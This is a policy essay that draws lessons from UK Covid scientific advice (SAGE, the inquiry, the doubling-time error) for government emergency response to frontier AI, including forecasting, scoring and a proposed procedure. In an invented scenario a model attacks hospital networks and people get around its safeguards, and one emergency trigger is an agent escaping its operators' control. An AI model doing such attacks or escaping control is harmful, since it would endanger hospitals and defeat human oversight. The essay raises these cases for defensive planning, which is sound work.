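SAGE's participants rarely learned what ministers did with their work. Whitty and Vallance took the advice into government but were careful not to report back on ministers' discussions. This protected SAGE from political influence, but James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said that advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". One adviser in Wales said the main sign that a piece of work was complete was that the questions stopped.

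An expert who hears nothing back can't tell whether the minister rejected the advice, misread it or never saw it. Each would call for a different approach next time. Vallance admitted that he and Whitty could have given the sub-groups more feedback. Two weeks after each decision, an official could send the experts half a page on which findings the minister used and what else affected the choice. Waiting until after the decision would stop ministers' preferences from influencing the advice.

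Michie, a psychologist who took part in SAGE and SPI-B, argues that relations between scientists and policymakers were one of many reasons why the UK did so badly despite good scientific advice. She also joined Independent SAGE, which tried to challenge the government from outside. David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, set it up in spring 2020, when the government was still keeping SAGE's minutes and the names of its participants secret. Michie said this secrecy was the main reason for the group.

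About a dozen scientists belonged to Independent SAGE. They held weekly public briefings, chose their own topics and recommended policies, which SAGE didn't do. This let them help people the official system had neglected, such as head teachers deciding how to reopen their schools. But scientists who campaign for a policy are less neutral judges of the evidence for it, and the group's name made it easy to confuse with SAGE.

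Independent SAGE was a better check on ministers than on the science. Its members later said they had never fundamentally disagreed with SAGE's advice, though they often criticised what ministers did with it. It's hard to say how much the group did to end the secrecy, since Vallance had already persuaded the Cabinet Office to release some of SAGE's papers in March.

A similar group for AI would have less evidence. Independent SAGE could use the government's published infection data, but outsiders can't test a company's unreleased model. They could still check the government's reasoning if it published enough of its test results.

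### The inquiry's verdict and the government's response

Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well, provided high-quality advice under sustained pressure and did not need fundamental change. The Institute for Government had come to a similar view during the pandemic, and thought chaotic decision-making at the top of government was a bigger problem than SAGE. Both relied a lot on the accounts of people who had given or received the advice, although Hallett's inquiry could check these against documents.

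A good process can still produce wrong advice. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the inquiry found that scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against an early lockdown.

The UK Government (2026) published its response in March and said it broadly agreed with Hallett. Apart from her proposal on Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, which was not for the UK government to answer, she made four formal recommendations on scientific advice:

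| Hallett's recommendation | The government's response |
|---|---|
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Done; their chief scientific advisers can observe from the start, and take part in some cases |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; better selection processes during 2026; open calls are a "longer-term ambition" |
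| Routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, and minutes, as early as possible | Will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable; the government of the day will weigh the risks |
| Give participants standard terms covering workload, pay, support and security | Review by 2027, with guidance on when their employers can claim compensation |

The promise on publication is the weakest. According to Research Professional News, official guidance from 2012 had already committed the government to releasing SAGE's papers, yet it didn't publish the minutes of the Covid meetings until 29 May 2020. The Institute for Government points out that it then sometimes missed its own one-month deadline. The government's response cites newer guidance, but the Cabinet Office's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) Guidance* (2024) describes itself as "not a substantive update".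 A full review will come only after the relevant parts of the inquiry end.

The government also made no specific promise to publish economic advice. During the pandemic there was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. In October 2020 Johnson was still writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Ministers deciding whether to delay an AI model will have the same problem if they know how dangerous it is but not what the delay would cost.

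### Rewriting "Is this model safe?"

A minister worried about a new model may simply ask whether it is safe. Experts can't give a useful answer, because the question doesn't specify whom the model might harm, how, or what the minister could do about it. They would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the minister's job.

An adviser could usually fix this in a ten-minute conversation. In an invented case, a company plans to release Model X in three weeks, and the minister turns out to be worried about attacks on hospitals. The commission might then read:

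> The minister must decide on Friday whether to ask the company to delay Model X by 60 days. By noon on Thursday, please advise:
>
> - How often could someone with ordinary computer skills use Model X to shut down a typical hospital's network, with the model's safeguards on and with them off?
> - How does that compare with the best model that person can already use?
> - How likely is someone to find a way around the safeguards within three months of release?
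> - How soon will a downloadable model be able to do the same?
> - What would a 60-day delay achieve, and what else might work? Include measures that look politically difficult, but do not recommend any of the options.

This commission states the decision to be made and the deadline, so the experts can judge how much detail is useful. It specifies an attacker, a target and a comparison, all of which they can test. It also instructs them not to guess at the minister's political limits, which the modellers did with lockdown. A single official should send it and keep a record of the reply, so that other departments don't ask the same people the same questions.

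The answer should fit on a page. With invented figures, it might look like this:

> In our tests, Model X with its safeguards off shut down a simulated hospital network in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 for the best existing model. With its safeguards on, Model X refused every time. We have high confidence in these results, but nobody was defending the network. We forecast an 80% chance that someone will publicly demonstrate a way around the safeguards within three months of release. Our confidence is moderate, because we have only four earlier models to go on. Two of our nine experts put the chance at 40%, because the company has redesigned its safeguards. A week of attacks by an outside team would help to settle this disagreement. We also forecast a 70% chance that a downloadable model will match these test results within eight months, but our confidence is low, because we have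 only two earlier cases. We also considered a scenario, which is not a forecast: if criminals get around the safeguards on the first day and no hospital has prepared, about 30 hospitals could lose access to patient records for a week. If the release goes ahead on schedule, about 20% of hospitals will have fixed their main weakness by then. Giving hospitals' security teams early access, without a delay, would raise this to about 45%, and a 60-day delay would raise it to about 70%. The finance ministry will send the cost of each option separately.

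If the answer gave only the 80% figure, the minister wouldn't know that two experts thought the safeguards would probably hold. If the other seven all said 80%, the average of all nine would be 71%, so the dissent doesn't change the average much. But the minister can learn from it which extra test would be most useful.

The numbers also prevent misunderstandings about words. GO-Science says SAGE sometimes used standard scales such as the one British intelligence analysts use, in which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. A minister who doesn't know the scale might take "likely" to mean 90%.

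### Scoring stated confidence

Another advantage of numbers is that someone can check them later. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each forecast, write the stated probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all *N* forecasts:

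$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

Suppose a unit gives each of ten claims an 80% probability and six come true. Each true claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each false one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Lower scores are better, and giving every claim a 50% probability would have scored 0.25, so the minister would have done better to assume 50% each time than to use the unit's probabilities.

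| Claims that come true, out of ten | Score if the unit said 80% | Score if it said 60% | Score if it said 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The Brier score gives experts a reason to be honest. If they think the chance is 60%, they can expect the best score by saying 60%. Saying 80% to get the minister's attention, or 50% to avoid blame, will tend to make their score worse.

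Ten claims are too few to judge a unit fairly. Even if each claim really had an 80% chance of coming true, six or fewer would come true about 12% of the time, assuming the claims were independent. With 50 claims, 30 or fewer would come true only about once in a thousand times, so bad luck would be a poor explanation for that result. A new unit might need a year or two to make 50 claims, so it should start recording them with its first piece of advice.

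The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A unit could do well by answering easy questions, such as whether next year's models will be better than this year's. It's therefore more informative to compare the unit with a university group or a few professional forecasters who answered the same questions. The score counts every forecast equally, so a unit could do well overall while being badly wrong about biological weapons. Somebody should review the most serious errors one by one.

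Forecasts can also change what happens. If the minister delays Model X and the company improves its safeguards in the meantime, the 80% forecast no longer applies to the model the public gets. The unit should state in the forecast any conditions it depends on, such as unchanged safeguards, and leave it unscored if they aren't met. The advisory committee that reviews the unit's work should decide which forecasts to score and whether they came true.

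## Giving advice fast enough in an emergency

Experts usually need a day or two to answer even a clear request for advice. In a fast-growing emergency the problem can nearly double in that time, so an answer that was right when they wrote it may be badly out of date when ministers act on it. This happened in Britain in March 2020, and the public record is now detailed enough to trace it almost day by day.

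### January to March 2020

SAGE, the UK's emergency advice group, first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. By 10 February its modelling sub-group, SPI-M-O, thought China had at least ten times as many cases as it had confirmed (*Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus*, 2020). Graham Medley, who co-chaired the sub-group, later said it was clear as early as February that the NHS would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known about this concern (BBC, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

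On 2 March the modellers estimated that each infected person in Wuhan had at first infected two or three others, and that new infections there had doubled every four to six days, according to a summary by POST, Parliament's science and technology office. They estimated that similar spread in Britain would infect about 80% of the population. The same group warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard. On 3 March Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a plan to contain the virus, then delay it, then limit the damage.

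Three weeks before the lockdown, advisers had a fair idea of how bad the epidemic could get but were much less sure how soon that could happen.

| March 2020 | What advisers thought | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Britain is four to five weeks behind Italy | No national restrictions |
| 12–13 | There are several times more cases than previously thought; science gives no reason to delay social distancing | Gave up trying to contain the virus; told people with symptoms to stay at home |
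| 16 | There may be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, doubling every five to six days | Told everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and travel |
| 18 | Britain is two to four weeks behind Italy; London's intensive care could be full in 15 days | Announced that schools would close |
| 20 | Intensive care cases are doubling every three to five days | Told pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
| 23 | Cases are doubling every three to four days; London's intensive care could be full within 10 days | Ordered people to stay at home |

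By 17 March Britain had confirmed 1,950 cases in total, fewer than the number of people SAGE thought were catching the virus every day.

### Five days or three

If cases double every *d* days, then after *t* days they have grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

SAGE worked with a doubling time of five to six days until about 20 March. On 23 March it corrected this to three to four days, as *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) records. The inquiry's first volume gives the same corrected figure, in a passage that WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, quotes. The difference sounds small, but it is not:

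| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 14 days | Days for London's intensive care to go from 100 patients to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2-fold | 5-fold | 18 |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold | 15 |
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 11-fold | 12 |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 25-fold | 9 |

The last column follows a paper that Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, sent Johnson on 18 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published. London had 800 intensive care beds and just over 100 Covid patients in them, so three doublings would fill the rest. At the faster of Whitty's two rates, a doubling every five days, London would run out of beds in 15 days, on 2 April. If cases doubled every three days, it would run out on 27 March.

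However, correcting the error might not have changed the right decision. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. Stricter measures on 18 March would therefore have started to relieve hospitals between 1 and 8 April, which was already about as late as the slow estimate allowed. Whitty also told Johnson in his paper that SAGE would need two to three weeks to see how well the measures of 16 March were working, so if they were not working, London could run out of beds before anyone knew.

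The five-to-six-day estimate was close to the figure observed in Wuhan, and the modellers had little British data to correct it with. In mid-March the country could do about 6,000 tests a day, mostly for people in hospital.

Accounts differ on how early SAGE asked for a lockdown. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that SAGE had recommended one on 16 or 18 March. *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023), a post on the julesandjames blog, argues that the minutes contradict this. Vallance said SAGE changed its mind because the estimated doubling time was corrected, but according to the post, the corrected figure appears in the minutes only on 23 March. The post seems to be right about the minutes. But the modellers' paper of 20 March already gave a doubling time of three to five days for intensive care cases, and advisers may have passed this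 on by phone. If the estimate did take three days to get from the modelling sub-group to SAGE, the epidemic roughly doubled in the meantime.

### What a week's delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports modelling showing that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), published by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represents bereaved families, puts that at 48% of first-wave deaths.

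The figure of 23,000 is rough. A 2021 model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London gave the same figure, but with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. The estimate also covers deaths only up to 1 July. People who escaped the virus in spring could still catch it in autumn, though by then doctors knew better how to treat it, and vaccines arrived in December.

A more basic objection is that lockdowns might not have saved many lives. UnHerd (2025) accuses the inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. People do cut their contacts without an order when they are frightened, so a model's estimate of a lockdown's effect can include changes they would have made anyway.

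Still, the estimate does not look inflated. If cases were doubling every three days and nothing else had changed, locking down a week earlier would have made the first wave about 80% smaller. The inquiry's figure of 48% is much lower, presumably because the advice of 16 March had already slowed the spread. The inquiry also thought that introducing those milder restrictions sooner might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The 23,000 figure doesn't measure that benefit. Acting sooner with milder restrictions may be the more useful lesson, since avoiding or shortening lockdown would have spared people some of the harm it did.

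### Did ministers wait for certainty?

Evans (2021), in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, compared the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings up to 23 March with 10 government press conferences and briefings. Evans concludes that early action was impossible because scientists and ministers both wanted a degree of certainty that required data that could not exist in time.

During an epidemic, a count such as "There are 87 people in intensive care" is nearly certain but not very useful. A minister needs to know something like "Intensive care will be full in two weeks", which goes further beyond the observations and rests on assumptions about the virus, the tests and how people will behave. Scientists normally spend months checking a claim like that before they rely on it. In an emergency, they have to give it as a judgment and say how unsure they are.

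Evans thinks the failure was mainly political, because anyone who read the minutes could see the uncertainties clearly. The Institute for Government agrees that ministers at times waited until the evidence was overwhelming, and says this appears to have been a big factor in the delay to the first lockdown. It sees the same habit in the late decision to require face masks.

I would not put all of the delay down to this, if only because minutes can't show what ministers were thinking.

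Evans did no interviews because Britain was then entering its second wave. Advisers also held back because they feared that suppressing the virus in spring would push the epidemic into winter, when hospitals are busiest. More certainty about how fast cases were doubling would not have resolved that concern.

Governments were late again in the autumn, when they knew far more. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Waiting for certainty can hardly explain the 18-day delay. Ministers also put off restrictions because they are costly and unpopular.

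### The cost of overreacting

Acting early also means acting on some dangers that never arrive. In July 2009 the British government published a reasonable worst case for swine flu of 65,000 deaths. It assumed that 30% of about 62 million people would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. Deirdre Hine's review of the response put the number of deaths at 457, about 0.7% of the worst case.

A worst case isn't a forecast, and the government cut this one sharply within months as better data came in. But preparing for the pandemic and responding to it cost about £1.2 billion, and the country ended up with far more vaccine than it used. Only one of the two main vaccine contracts had a break clause, so Britain had to negotiate its way out of the other. Hine still judged the response proportionate.

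Comparing £1.2 billion with 23,000 lives makes early action look like an easy choice, but it isn't a fair comparison, because a lockdown costs vastly more than spare vaccine. How sure ministers need to be depends on the measure. Suppose a precaution costs *C* if the danger turns out not to be real, and prevents a net loss of *L* if it is. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability *p* of real danger satisfies

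$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If limiting access to a new AI model for two weeks would cost £50 million and could prevent a net loss of £950 million, the minister should act if the probability that the threat is real is above 5%. An adviser who says "this is probably a false alarm, but there's a 10% chance it isn't" has given the minister a good reason to act. If the same precaution cost £950 million and could prevent a net loss of only £50 million, the threshold would be 95%. Advisers estimate that probability, and ministers have to decide how much weight to put on each kind of loss.

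The formula leaves out two things. Waiting can bring better information, which favours delay if the problem is growing slowly. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to listen, so a government should start with measures it can easily reverse.

### The same sum for AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's older estimate of about seven months.

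A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6 doublings:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 18 months | Mid-2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 9.5 months | September 2027 |

An adviser still using the seven-month figure would be wrong by a factor of three after a year. SAGE's error in March 2020 reached about the same size in two weeks.

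At this rate, yearly advice goes out of date quickly. If a report gives the horizon as 27 hours and the trend holds, the horizon will be about 270 hours when the next edition comes out. After six months, the reported figure will already be too low by a factor of three. Quarterly updates would keep the error below a factor of two. Yearly reports are still worth writing, because methods and long-running risks change more slowly, but a minister shouldn't rely on them for what models can do now.

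The trend may not hold, though, and the time horizon is easy to misread. It measures how long a task takes a human, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The humans are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, but not for a hospital that needs the job done properly the first time.

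The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large in the 27-hour figure would move the 167-hour date by a little over four months either way. In January, METR's suite already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and METR (2026) said it was working on raising the suite's ceiling.

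Real work may be harder than any of these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. This gap is a serious objection to using the trend to predict when AI will do whole jobs. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a network is more like a test with a checkable answer than most office work is.

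Progress could also be faster than the trend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, perhaps mostly because AI is helping with the research. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, though they published quickly and warn of possible errors. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would reach 167 hours in less than five months.

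An adviser can give the minister two dates, one based on the current trend and one on a faster trend, and ask which decisions would have to start now if the earlier date were right.

### Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first real test of emergency advice on frontier AI. In April, the same month the first version appeared, the British institute, AISI, found that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended test network, but might not succeed against a better-defended one. This is about as good as early advice gets, because it gave ministers a clear finding and its main limit while the question was still open.

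The US government was less ready and had to improvise its response, even though IFP says it had over a year of warning that models were approaching this level.

In June the government went further and imposed export controls on Mythos and its sister model, Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer it resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, the former AI czar; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; and several business leaders. Politico listed seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, a list Transformer repeats. None of them worked for the US testing centre, then called CAISI. Its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

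CAISI seems to have tested the model before the restrictions, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. CAISI was therefore not slow, but its tests apparently had little influence. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for terms more favorable to industry. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decision to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reached the public on 9 July.

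This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and the government has published neither CAISI's results nor its full reasons for the restrictions. The restrictions may have been justified, and officials may have known more about CAISI's findings than their critics realise. But nobody outside government can check whether a different test result would have led to a different decision.

AISI also had the easier job. The British government had no power to restrict an American model, so the institute never had to compete with Treasury secretaries and business leaders for influence over a decision of that size. Its results show that a technical unit can be quick and clear, but they are little evidence of whether British ministers would have listened.

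A good emergency procedure has to prevent both slow action and decisions made without scientists. The British government was slow to act in March 2020, even though scientists were involved in its discussions. In June 2026 the American government acted quickly, but its scientists seem to have been mostly uninvolved in the decision.

### What governments have planned so far

Neither the British nor the American government seems to have published an emergency plan specifically for frontier AI, though either may have a secret one. Britain would presumably use its emergency committee, COBR, and its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends adding AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents.

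The Action Plan also proposes a centre where banks, utilities and other critical services would report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could fix the same weakness. IFP thinks a testing centre with $26 million a year could contribute very little to this, and the US centre had only about $15 million in the 2026 financial year.

China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security among the risks it covers. Other governments have mainly set deadlines for companies to report incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California gives developers 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. These rules get information to the government, but they don't assign anyone to read reports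 overnight or define what that person may do in response.

### An emergency procedure for AI

**Triggers.** The government should write down in advance what will activate the emergency group, so that nobody has to persuade a minister first. For example:

- A model takes over the testing unit's hardest simulated network in more than half of its runs.
- Two operators of critical services report attacks by the same model within 48 hours.
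- Someone steals or publishes a model that its developer had restricted because of its abilities.
- A company or a testing unit loses control of an agent that can reach outside systems.

A trigger should only start a meeting. If a false alarm takes a day from a dozen people, at £1,000 each, it costs £12,000, so the government can afford one every month. It couldn't reasonably restrict a model that often, so a restriction needs a separate decision.

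Suppose the group needs two people on call at any time in each of five fields, such as cyber defence, biology, model testing, hospital systems and economics. If each person is on call one week in six, the on-call list needs 60 people. They should all have security clearance and declare their financial ties before they join. The list also needs someone at each major developer who will answer the phone at night. A small country could share some of the places with an ally.

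**The first day and the first week.** The times below are a suggestion, and a government should adjust them after its first exercise.

| By | Task |
|---|---|
| Hour 2 | The duty officer confirms the trigger, calls the group, asks the company to preserve its records, and names the minister who will decide |
| Hour 6 | The group sends one page on what it knows, what it doesn't know, and which decision cannot wait |
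| Hour 24 | The testing unit reports first results; cyber defenders get access to the model; the minister decides on any temporary measures |
| Day 3 | A second team or an allied institute repeats the most important test |
| Day 5 | People who had no part in the advice look for the weakest point in it |
| Day 7 | The group revises its estimates, and the government publishes what it safely can |

The six-hour page should always include a faster growth rate than the one the experts believe is correct. Whitty's paper of 18 March 2020 could have included a line for a three-day doubling without anyone being sure of that figure. Johnson would then have seen that London might have nine days instead of 15.

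The government needs a short list of measures that a named minister, or a deputy, has the authority to take on the first day of an emergency, even with partial evidence. These might include asking a company to limit access, warning hospitals and banks, and giving defenders the model early. Lawyers should check beforehand which existing powers allow each measure, because officials in a hurry will use whatever law is easiest to reach for, as they perhaps did with export controls. Every restriction should lapse after 14 days unless the minister renews it.

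The head of the testing unit should attend the first meeting. A civil servant should record which findings the minister had seen when deciding, and what else influenced the decision. The record takes about ten minutes to write, and one would have resolved most of the open questions about the Mythos decision.

**Exercises.** Britain practised for a pandemic many times, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* has a timeline of key exercises from 2003 to 2018. One of them, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, found that the country was not prepared for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, but the government had not finished acting on its lessons when Covid arrived. An exercise is only worth holding if somebody has a deadline for fixing the problems it reveals. For AI, two short exercises a year would be better than a large one every three years, because the models will have changed completely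 within three years. The organisers should sometimes give the experts a wrong growth estimate, to see how long they take to notice and who hears about it.

In most earlier crises, SAGE met no more than five times, and the responsible department took over after the first weeks. During Covid, Downing Street kept SAGE going even after COBR had stopped meeting. An AI emergency group should hand over to the standing technical unit after four weeks unless the minister gives a written reason for keeping the group going.

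Before the group stands down, it should agree on what would make it reconvene. The inquiry found that none of Britain's four governments paid enough attention in summer 2020 to a possible second wave, so they had few plans ready when it came. After an AI emergency, the equivalent of a second wave might be a downloadable model that can do what the restricted one did. If the testing unit expects one in about six months, somebody should note the expected date and start preparing the hospitals now.
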